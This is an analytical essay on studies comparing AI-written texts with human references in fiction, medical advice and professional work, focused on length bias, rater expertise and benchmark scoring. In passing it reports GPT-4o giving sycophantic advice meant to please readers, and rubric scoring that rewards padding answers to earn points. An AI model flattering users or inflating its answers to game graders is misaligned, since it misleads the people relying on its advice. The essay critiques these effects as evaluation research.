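*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful reply when asking for help and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning then pushed one version of the model towards helpful replies and away from harmful ones, and another only towards helpful replies. Neither version was first trained to imitate human demonstrations, as OpenAI's preference-trained models had been.

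To compare these models with people, the researchers hired writers on Upwork, where the freelance news summarisers also came from. They chose people with successful past work and good reviews, showed them some examples, and asked them to write both sides of conversations between a user and a nearly ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the last reply from each conversation and had both models write their own. Crowdworkers ranked the three replies, preferring the helpful-and-harmless model's to the writer's 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's to the writer's 51% of the time.

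For each question, a model wrote 17 replies, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the one in the middle. That reply would outrank a fresh reply from the same model half the time, so the selection gave the models no advantage. WebGPT submitted the best of 64 answers, so its identical 56% against hired writers depended on selecting the best answer, unlike Anthropic's.

The models had a different advantage because they had learned from the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also did the ranking, while the writers had only a few examples to guide them.

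In the crowdworkers' own conversations, the helpful-only model usually did better on helpfulness, but on the writers' questions it did worse than the other model. Bai and colleagues presume this is because the writers' questions differed from the ones crowdworkers normally ask. They describe both models as roughly comparable to the writers, which seems a fair reading of 51% and 56%.

### A professional writer on fracking

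In one of the three examples that Bai and colleagues print, the user isn't sure how fracking works. The user has heard that it harms the environment but creates jobs, and asks the assistant for all the information it has.

The hired writer's 37-word reply begins, "I don't know exactly how it works". The writer then says that fracking causes pollution and earthquakes and often puts workers in danger, and adds that spills and other accidents occur in 16% of all fracking operations, a figure Bai and colleagues consider arguably misleading. The model's 86-word reply explains that fracking means injecting water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure to release oil, then covers the jobs, the environmental concerns and the arguments on each side.

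The model's reply is more than twice as long as the writer's, and part of it is padding, since three of its four sentences mention environmental harm. Cutting the second and fourth sentences would leave 52 words and almost the same content. The shortened reply would still answer the user's main question, which the writer's reply never does. A rater who chose the model's reply might well have done so for its content.

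The writer had also picked the subject. The task, as Bai and colleagues describe it, did not require a question about fracking, and a writer who knew nothing about it could have asked about something more familiar. Anthropic had paid for skill in writing, but a good reply required knowledge of oil extraction, or at least the time and willingness to look it up. Judged on that knowledge, the reply is a weak reference, even though a professional wrote it.

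The writers do better in the other two examples. In one, a user asks for the mistakes in a short text about shopping to be corrected. The writer and the model make the same corrections, but the model adds a 21-word explanation that is partly wrong. It mentions a confusion of "shop" with "shoppe" that isn't in the text, and missing auxiliary verbs where the missing word was "the". In the other, about the origin of the word "gaol", the writer's reply is longer, at 74 words to the model's 57. The model's reply contains errors that, according to Bai and colleagues, most readers would miss without a reference book.

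In the section on this comparison, Bai and colleagues report neither average lengths nor any control for length. The model's lead is small enough that length could explain all of it. If the odds of winning rose in proportion to length, replies averaging 27% longer than the writers' texts would win 56% of the time against equally good texts. The model's reply was more than 27% longer in two of the three printed examples, but three examples chosen as illustrations can't establish an average.

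Bai and colleagues were more worried about the questions. They thought many were "softball questions" that were common, open-ended, easy for a model, and of little practical value to ask an assistant. They expected that they could write many questions that people would answer better than the models, which they had spent tens or hundreds of hours using. They also expected a capable human assistant, working by chat without internet access, to be considerably more useful than either model.

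Their point about "gaol" also affects how far the 56% can be trusted. Once a model's mistakes become too subtle for crowdworkers to notice, training on the crowdworkers' choices no longer discourages those mistakes. When the same people judge a comparison, they miss the same mistakes and give a careful writer no credit for getting the details right.

### Imitating fifty authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers as raters. Nearly all came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. Several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers.

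Each task was to write a passage in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Alice Munro. The instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what happens in a real passage by that author. Three writers imitated each author, for a total of 150 passages. The writers chose whom to imitate, earned $75 per passage, and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same instructions.

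The instructions also set the same word count for people and models, up to 450 words. In one printed example, both sides seem to have kept to it. The human passage and GPT-4o's each have about 315 words, and the passage by a specially trained version of GPT-4o has about 325. Because people and models worked from the same summary, their passages also cover much the same events, so neither side could gain much by including more.

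Three of the MFA-trained writers and about 20 college-educated readers, drawn from a group of 516 recruited online, judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. Nobody told either group which passages came from a model. The table shows how often each group thought the model's passage was better written.

| Model | MFA-trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
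| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, also trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The three prompted models have an average win rate of 27% among the trained writers and 57% among the general readers. Both groups judged the same passages at the same lengths, so the difference comes from the readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also report odds ratios, which make these preferences look stronger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. A win rate of 58% means ordinary odds of about 1.4 to 1, but they report it in their abstract as an odds ratio of 1.87.

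In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a follow-up on the same passages, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) decided each pair by majority vote and report that experts preferred the human text to the prompted models' in 82.7% of cases. This preference is no stronger than before, because if three readers each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, a majority of them will choose it about 82% of the time.

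### What each group of readers noticed

Every reader had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the explanations and found that the general readers mostly wrote about whether a passage flowed well, was clearly organised and easy to follow. The trained writers wrote more, 126 words on average compared with 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images.

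These standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same sentence. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, but Wallace was known for very long sentences, so they also made it a good imitation.

The trained writers objected to clichés, ornate language and explanations of what a scene had already made clear. In a passage imitating Tony Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out as gay to his family and colleagues by email and is oddly disappointed when they take it well. GPT-4o compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers singled out the simile, and all three preferred the human passage.

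General readers also disagreed among themselves far more than the trained writers did. Their agreement on quality (Fleiss' kappa) for the prompted models was 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. GPT-4o's 62% win rate among general readers therefore averages over very different tastes, and few of its passages would have pleased nearly everyone.

### Training on the authors' own books

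The researchers bought the available ebooks of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. The training data excluded the original passage that each writing task was based on.

GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, but this new step was imitation training, which used no preference data and taught the model only to reproduce good prose. Its win rate among trained writers rose from 19% to 58%, a gain of 1.74 in log-odds, compared with 0.35 among general readers. The two GPT-4o figures don't cover exactly the same authors, since the prompted version imitated all 50, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gain among trained writers.

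In the Kant example, three trained readers compared the model's new version with the same human passage that had beaten its prompted version, and all three preferred the new one. They praised its distinctive narrative voice, which they found funnier and closer to the character.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from removing typical features of chatbot prose. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of those from the specially trained models. In comparisons using models without the extra training, trained writers were less likely to choose a passage the more confidently Pangram flagged it. This effect was much weaker among general readers. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that safety training and preference optimisation may discourage some forms of conflict or transgression in fiction. If so, imitating good books may have reversed some of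 the effects of preference training, though Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test a version of GPT-4o without preference training.

The result is consistent with the rule that a perfect imitator should score about 50%, because that rule compares an imitator with the people it learned from. Here the model learned from Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and its opponents were younger writers imitating them. The researchers left the famous authors' own passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The 58% therefore doesn't show whether the model could match those authors.

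The 58% is also less certain than one would expect from 270 judgments, because the trained writers' judgments all concern the same 30 model passages, one for each author. Chakrabarty and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 64%, which accounts for each reader having judged several pairs, but not for the possibility that another 30 passages from the same models would have been better or worse.

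### Were these the writers' best passages?

By the usual standards, the human passages are strong references. The writers had relevant training, detailed instructions, reasonable pay and as much time as they wanted. But one writer said in a follow-up interview that their time was limited and that they had partly treated the task as paid labour. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the writers may not have done their best work for money, since writers usually do their best work for its own sake. They also note that people with MFA training may not be especially good at mimicry. A writer who has spent years developing a personal style might have written a better passage without having to imitate anyone.

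The researchers also helped the specially trained models by generating a new passage when one left out required content or copied the original author word for word. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. They describe no such editing for the human passages, and "fantasizing" is still misspelled in the one about Kant. Copy-editing might have won the writers a few more comparisons, although readers mentioned voice and imagery much more than spelling when explaining their choices.

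The models were also trained on much more of each author's work. Training used on average 583 times as many tokens as the writers' instructions contained. Many of the writers probably knew the authors' books already, since they could choose whom to imitate, but few people could study an author's complete works for a $75 assignment.

Passages this short don't test plot or structure. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that models could not yet produce coherent long-form fiction unaided, and *The AI Fiction Paradox*, from March 2026, also calls this difficult. Its preliminary results on complete AI-generated novels suggest that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work. All the models in the experiment with MFA writers date from 2024, so newer ones might do better with prompting alone.

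### Readers who suspect a machine

Several of the trained writers said in interviews that they were familiar with the feel of AI writing, so they may have guessed, without being told, which of the prompted passages came from a model and marked those passages down for it.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much knowing who wrote a passage affects how readers judge it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They gave GPT-4 a plain version of the anecdote and had it write retellings in 30 of the same styles. Then 556 people compared GPT-4's passages with an English translation of Queneau's and chose which fitted each style better.

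Without labels, they chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the labels alone caused the differences.

An effect of this size would not explain the prompted models' low win rate among trained writers. Correct labels lowered GPT-4's log-odds by 0.30 compared with no labels. If every trained writer had recognised every model passage and reacted just as strongly, removing that reaction would raise the prompted models' average win rate from 27% to about 34%. Professional writers may feel more strongly about AI than Haverals and Martin's participants did, but the effect would have to be more than three times as large to raise the win rate to 50%.

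### Raters who share the writers' skill

The general readers' 57% preference for prompted fiction is almost the same as the 56% preference Anthropic's crowdworkers showed for its helpful-and-harmless model. Lay readers gave a similar result in a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's.

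In fiction, one result could easily be mistaken for a slight advantage for models over professional writers, but the models lost heavily when other trained writers did the judging. Anthropic's comparison used only crowdworkers as raters, so we don't know whether the hired writers would have agreed with them about one another's replies.

The general readers' verdict probably matters more for book sales. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) argues that their preferences make it plausible for AI-written books to compete with the books that models learned from. The trained writers are better placed to judge literary quality, but they are not neutral, because they were judging work by people from similar programmes. One of them compared the uniform voice of AI to the uniformity that MFA programmes encourage.

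Skilled raters do not always favor the human text either, since the same group of writers preferred the output of the models trained on books. The outcome depends on which text has faults the rater can recognize. A petroleum engineer comparing the two replies about fracking would probably have judged the hired writer's more harshly than the crowdworkers did, while an etymologist might have rejected the model's account of "gaol".

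## Medical replies: doctors on Reddit and doctors with time to write (2023–2026)

In medicine, researchers can recruit specialists to write the human texts and to judge them. A comparison published in 2023 used health professionals as judges, but its human replies came from doctors volunteering on a Reddit forum, and ChatGPT beat them easily. OpenAI later gave doctors unlimited time to write. Its models still scored higher, though the size of their lead depends partly on how many points the test deducts for length.

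### ChatGPT against volunteer doctors

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 random exchanges from r/AskDocs, a forum where people post medical questions and moderators verify the credentials of the professionals who answer. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three members of a team of five health professionals read both replies, in random order and without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one.

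Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply to the doctor's in 78.6% of 585 judgments. On average, they rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors'. The relative gap in empathy was even wider. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, and a quarter of the doctors' replies had 17 words or fewer.

Some of the extra words in ChatGPT's replies were useful. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor wrote that they would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye after any chemical splash, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT also explained how to flush the eye, for how long, and which symptoms needed urgent attention. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply.

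The judges' preference in another case is harder to attribute to medical content. A runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The doctor who replied listed eight warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT also listed eight signs and added reassurance and general advice about head injuries. The judges gave the doctor's reply the higher average score for quality, 4.67 to 4.33 out of 5, but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which they had scored twice as high for empathy.

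A short reply could still win. On a question about a lingering cough, two of the three judges preferred the doctor's reply, which told the patient to try a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma. ChatGPT's much longer reply recommended fluids, a humidifier and over-the-counter remedies.

### Doctors who wrote more

Ayers and colleagues also looked separately at the doctors' longer replies.

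| Doctors' replies | ChatGPT's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 0.49 |

On the log-odds scale, ChatGPT's lead over the longest quarter of the doctors' replies is 62% smaller than its lead over all of them. These longer replies were still shorter on average than ChatGPT's. The longest quarter begins at about 62 words, and the published average and quartiles imply a mean of at most about 175 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. If the mean was 120 words, and the lead kept shrinking at the same rate for each proportional increase in length, the lead would be close to zero at 211 words.

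That extrapolation is crude, and the 62% is uncertain. The published 95% confidence interval, 54% to 69%, is probably too narrow. It is about what 147 independent judgments would give, but these judgments cover only about 49 questions, with three judges reading the same pair of replies for each.

The longer replies may also have won more often because their writers had thought more about the questions. Either way, the 78.6% figure depends heavily on many of the doctors having written very short replies.

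### Why a forum reply is a weak reference

The doctors on r/AskDocs had the right expertise, but they were answering strangers without pay, and they couldn't examine anyone or read a medical record. Nobody had asked them to be thorough or comforting. One told a worried patient that a lump was not an emergency and that a regular appointment would do. That helps someone decide whether to go to the hospital, but it looks curt beside three paragraphs from ChatGPT. As with the Reddit answers to general questions, the judges applied standards the writers had never agreed to meet.

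Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may write differently to patients they know, and that ChatGPT could have seemed more empathetic because its replies were longer. They also acknowledge that the judges were coauthors of the paper and that nobody checked the replies separately for accuracy.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* answers part of this criticism. It repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy, so the result doesn't depend on using coauthors as judges. The result also appears with newer models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, replies by Reddit users tagged as physicians received negative ratings at least 45% of the time in nine of ten areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro received positive ratings more than 90% of the time in nine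 areas, and GPT-5 did so in seven. These ratings suggest that many of the forum replies were poor by the assessors' standards, not just worse than a strong model's.

Doctors have also won with shorter texts. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in real-world advice on drug treatment, although their median answer was 77 words long and the chatbot's was 186. However, the evaluators correctly identified nearly every chatbot answer, so their opinion of AI may have affected their scores. In the empathy experiment, online participants rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them, whoever the real author was.

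Researchers could have removed most of the length difference by asking ChatGPT for replies about as long as the doctors' replies. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) did this with ten exchanges from real patient records in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*. They studied whether people could tell the two apart and how far they trusted chatbots, so their survey doesn't provide a length-controlled version of the 78.6%. Using the same instruction for the forum questions would have tested whether ChatGPT could write a better 52-word reply, but not how well a doctor could do with 211 words.

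### Improving the Reddit replies

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI advice on self-discipline, and also tried improving weak human texts. They chose 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum with more than two million members. For each post, they took the top-voted reply and another highly ranked one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write their own. The raters were people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, and they didn't know which replies came from models.

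The raters ranked both models above the top-voted replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-4o's replies seemed more intended to please the reader.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a language model find gaps in the replies and revise them. The revised human replies ranked first overall, while revised GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The Reddit users' advice was evidently good enough to compete once a model had revised it. But the revised replies are no longer a purely human reference, and the revisions may have made them longer as well as clearer. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to pay the original writers to revise their own advice within the same word limit.

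### Doctors with unlimited time

OpenAI commissioned medical answers for two tests of its models. The first, HealthBench, appeared in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each with a rubric listing what a reply should or shouldn't do.

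HealthBench uses a model judge, GPT-4.1, to check each reply against a rubric, rather than having anyone choose between two replies. Each criterion carries points, and a reply can lose points for harmful or mistaken advice. The score is the total points earned divided by the total positive points available.

A rubric might give 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about current medicines and 4 for describing warning signs, and deduct 5 for a wrong dose. A short reply that does the first two scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. A longer reply that does all three scores 100%, or 75% if it also gives a wrong dose. Extra text that meets none of the criteria does not change the score, so this scoring encourages replies that mention anything that might earn points.

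The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than answers doctors wrote themselves. GPT-4.1 also agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. In tests from September 2024, doctors improved answers from older models, so they could find and correct faults in a model's answer even though a doctor writing from scratch might have produced a lower-scoring one.

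HealthBench Professional followed in 2026. In each of its 525 cases, a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The reader is now a professional who wants help with a diagnosis, a document or the research literature.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors who wrote the human answers had unlimited time and internet access, which removes the most obvious weaknesses of the forum replies. About a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share. If anything, this selection should have helped the doctors, since nobody chose cases to expose human weaknesses.

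Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, list the scores that OpenAI published, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The doctors scored almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and well above Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored 4.4 points higher than the doctors. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace for medical professionals that runs on GPT-5.4, scored 15.3 points higher than the doctors, so 10.9 points of its lead come from what the workspace adds to the model. OpenScholar's search and revision similarly improved GPT-4o's results.

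These scores can't be converted into win rates like those in the forum comparison. A lead of 4.4 points means that the leading answers earned slightly more of the available points on average, and a clinician who saw both answers might still have chosen the doctor's. Doctors with unlimited time may also not put in unlimited effort. A doctor may stop once the answer would satisfy a colleague, even though other doctors' rubrics also award points for things the colleague already knows.

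Details of the test can change a score by more than GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which makes MDIA, a medical system that passes each case through a series of models with different roles. When they changed the judge from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one version of MDIA scored almost ten points higher. A more generous judge would presumably raise the doctors' scores too, but perhaps not by the same amount. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician had sent more than one message, and giving MDIA only the last message lowered its overall score by about six points.

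OpenAI also had a possible conflict of interest, since it designed the test, graded it with its own model, and released it alongside the product that ranked first. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* that, in automated grading generally, agreement with doctors doesn't rule out biases that a model judge shares with the models it grades.

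### A price for every character

HealthBench Professional deducts points for length, so that models can't raise their scores simply by writing more. If s is the rubric score on a scale of 0 to 1,

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000),

where length is in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the reference length. Multiplying 2,400 by 0.0000294 gives 0.071, so the answer loses about 7 points out of 100, and a rubric score of 60 becomes 53.

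The formula subtracts one point for every 340 characters, or roughly 55 English words, beyond 2,000 characters. An extra paragraph of that size improves the adjusted score only if it adds more than one point to the rubric score. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate, but the gain can't exceed 5.9 points, which limits how much the adjustment could have helped doctors who wrote brief answers.

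This formula doesn't need a second text for comparing lengths, unlike the regression for the Reddit summaries. But it penalizes the 500 characters that take an answer from 2,000 to 2,500 as much as the 500 that take it from 9,500 to 10,000, and readers probably value the first addition more.

Doubling c would raise the deduction for the 4,400-character answer from 7 to 14 points. Zhao and colleagues show one way to estimate a slope like c. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 clinical questions and asked each model for a concise, a default and a detailed answer. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose with length for both models.

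The researchers calculated a slope for each model on each of two kinds of question. The four slopes averaged 0.0000575 per character, or almost six points per 1,000 characters. That is nearly twice OpenAI's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues used a different scoring system, and all their questions and answers were in Chinese, which generally conveys more meaning per character than English.

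In an ordinary regression, the effect of length can be confused with the writer's skill, because better writers may also write more. Having the same model answer the same question at different lengths avoids this problem. But like other length controls, it removes credit for relevant facts as well as padding, because a model asked for more detail will add both.

Zhao and colleagues used their slope to adjust the scores of ten models. On questions based on real laboratory reports, the ranking didn't change. On simpler written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 points to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which had been fourth and rose from 44.2 to 45.6. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, had led by 20 points and stayed first with 65.8.

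### When a shorter answer loses what the patient needs

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the penalty can discourage useful content. When they grouped MDIA's answers by length, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47, because they left out specific facts that the rubrics required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71. These groups contain different cases, so they don't show whether a longer answer to the same question would score higher. An unusually short answer may also be a sign that the system lacked the information to answer fully.

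They then tested this more directly by telling MDIA to keep its answers under 3,000 characters by removing filler and repetition, but never drug names, doses, time limits or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score from GPT-5.4 rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

Although the score rose, MDIA seems to have cut more than padding. At those average lengths, the deduction falls by 4.7 points, from 7.0 to 2.3. If the shorter answers had kept everything the rubrics rewarded, the score should have risen by that much, but it rose by only 1.1.

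| Version of MDIA | Average characters | Score before deduction (calculated) | Deduction | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 4,383 | 68.7 | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Shorter answers | 2,789 | 65.0 | 2.3 | 62.7 |

The calculated scores are correct only if both published figures include the deduction, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco's explanation of the rise implies. If they do, the shorter answers scored 3.6 points lower on the rubrics, and the length adjustment reversed the order of the two versions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the shorter version also scored lower in the main results table (65.9 compared with 67.7), but a footnote swaps the two figures.

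The published scores are too close to establish which version is better, since each has a standard error of about 2.3 points. But the example shows the trade-off that the length penalty creates for developers. MDIA's answers became more than a third shorter but lost some content that doctors had thought worth including. A busy clinician might welcome the shorter answers, but a patient whose answer lost the one relevant warning would not. The penalty doesn't account for this difference because it deducts a fixed amount per character.

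Shortening OpenScholar's answers by a similar amount caused little apparent loss, but its raters compared whole answers, and a rater can overlook a missing fact. With a rubric, an answer loses credit for every listed fact it omits. The rubric is therefore a better test of what shortening removes, provided that the doctors who wrote it listed only what the reader needed.

### Longer answers that clinicians prefer

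Expert raters may be less likely to reward length for its own sake, but the risk remains. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made the choices without knowing which models they were comparing. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

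The answers clinicians preferred were longer than the ones they rejected, but clinicians gave 49.7% of long answers a negative score for harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of short ones, and the failure rates for accuracy were almost the same. A longer answer has more room for a dangerous recommendation, which may be harder to notice among several good ones.

The difference doesn't prove that writing more made the answers worse. Long case descriptions also had higher failure rates than short ones, and complicated cases may lead models to write more. The failure rates also need caution. None of the 12 models the paper lists individually failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time, so the figures for long and short answers must have been calculated differently from the per-model rates.

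In a smaller set of 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the two answers also scored both. Clinicians rarely chose the answer they had scored lower, doing so in 4.0% of cases for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. Much more often, the two answers had equal scores and something else decided the choice. The preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one in 46% of cases.

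To find out what that something was, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the choices from different features of the answers. They measured the predictions with a pseudo-R², which shows how much a statistical model improves on guessing, where zero means no improvement. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, scored 0.59. All the features together scored 0.73.

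The surface features did slightly better, but the two groups overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raises the measure by about 0.18, while doing the reverse raises it by about 0.14. "Surface" is also too dismissive a label for clarity and completeness, which clinicians scored themselves. An answer that omits a warning sign, for example, is both incomplete and less safe. The analysis gives no separate figure for length, so we can't tell how much of the 0.59 would remain if the answers had been equally long.

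In practice, a preference ranking can hide differences in risk. GPT-OSS 120B, which clinicians preferred most strongly, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models didn't all receive the same cases, so these figures don't establish that one is safer, but anyone choosing a medical model would want to investigate the difference.

A length penalty would not reliably fix this, because it penalizes a necessary warning as much as a harmful suggestion. Elhassan and colleagues recommend publishing the rate of unsafe answers separately from the preference ranking. They also tried reversing a clinician's vote whenever that clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. Judging by the smaller set of comparisons, this would change at most about 6% of votes, yet it reordered the models.

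## Work products by experienced professionals: GDPval (2025–2026)

OpenAI scored answers in its medical tests against rubrics, but for GDPval, a broader test of office work, it had professionals compare a model's work directly with work by someone in their own occupation. The human work cost far more than in the earlier comparisons. The average task represents $361 of labour at median wages, while the freelance news summaries cost $4 each. The professionals' work beat every model's in the original 2025 study, but by April 2026 it was clearly losing to that of the best models. The published results don't show how much the length or appearance of the documents contributed.

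### The professionals and their tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Each had at least four years' experience, and the average was 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one in ten.

The professionals drew the tasks from their own jobs. For each task, they wrote a request, attached any files it needed, and supplied a finished deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. In an example on the team's *GDPval* poster (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn written instructions and screenshots into a PDF guide to handling reservations. The guide must be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print, so the task includes its appearance as well as its content.

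The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results cover 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task in the full set went through at least three human reviews. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. OpenAI also excluded from the 220 any task that failed its quality checks, which probably removed some of the weakest human work.

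Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at 404 minutes, or almost seven hours, but their table of task characteristics gives a mean of 9.5 hours, a median of five and a maximum of 100. The professionals estimated these times, and colleagues checked them. The estimates are for how long the work takes on the job, so they don't establish how long anyone spent on the deliverable that OpenAI used.

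### More than an hour for each comparison

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the deliverables. They read the request and its files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables, and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, while OpenScholar's raters had spent about five minutes.

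OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't alter the documents, so graders could sometimes guess a document's source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two graders agreed about the same deliverable 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement with a win or a loss. This average covers both strong and weak models, and graders agree more easily on weak ones. GPT-4o lost about 88% of its comparisons, so two graders who picked the human at that rate without reading anything would agree 78% of the time, compared with about half the time in an even contest. Patwardhan and colleagues report higher agreement on the less capable models in a later version of their paper, so graders probably agreed less than 71% of the time on the close contests, which matter most.

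OpenAI also asked a new set of professionals to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They rated 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The researchers report no such check on the comparisons GPT-5 won, and a second look would presumably have reversed some of those too, so this result doesn't mean GPT-5's score should be higher.

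### What "wins or ties" hides

OpenAI's main score is the share of comparisons in which graders thought the model's deliverable was at least as good as the professional's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports the scores of the first four models below, all from the original study. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the 2026 scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives the score for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

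| Model | Results published | Model won or tied | Professional won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

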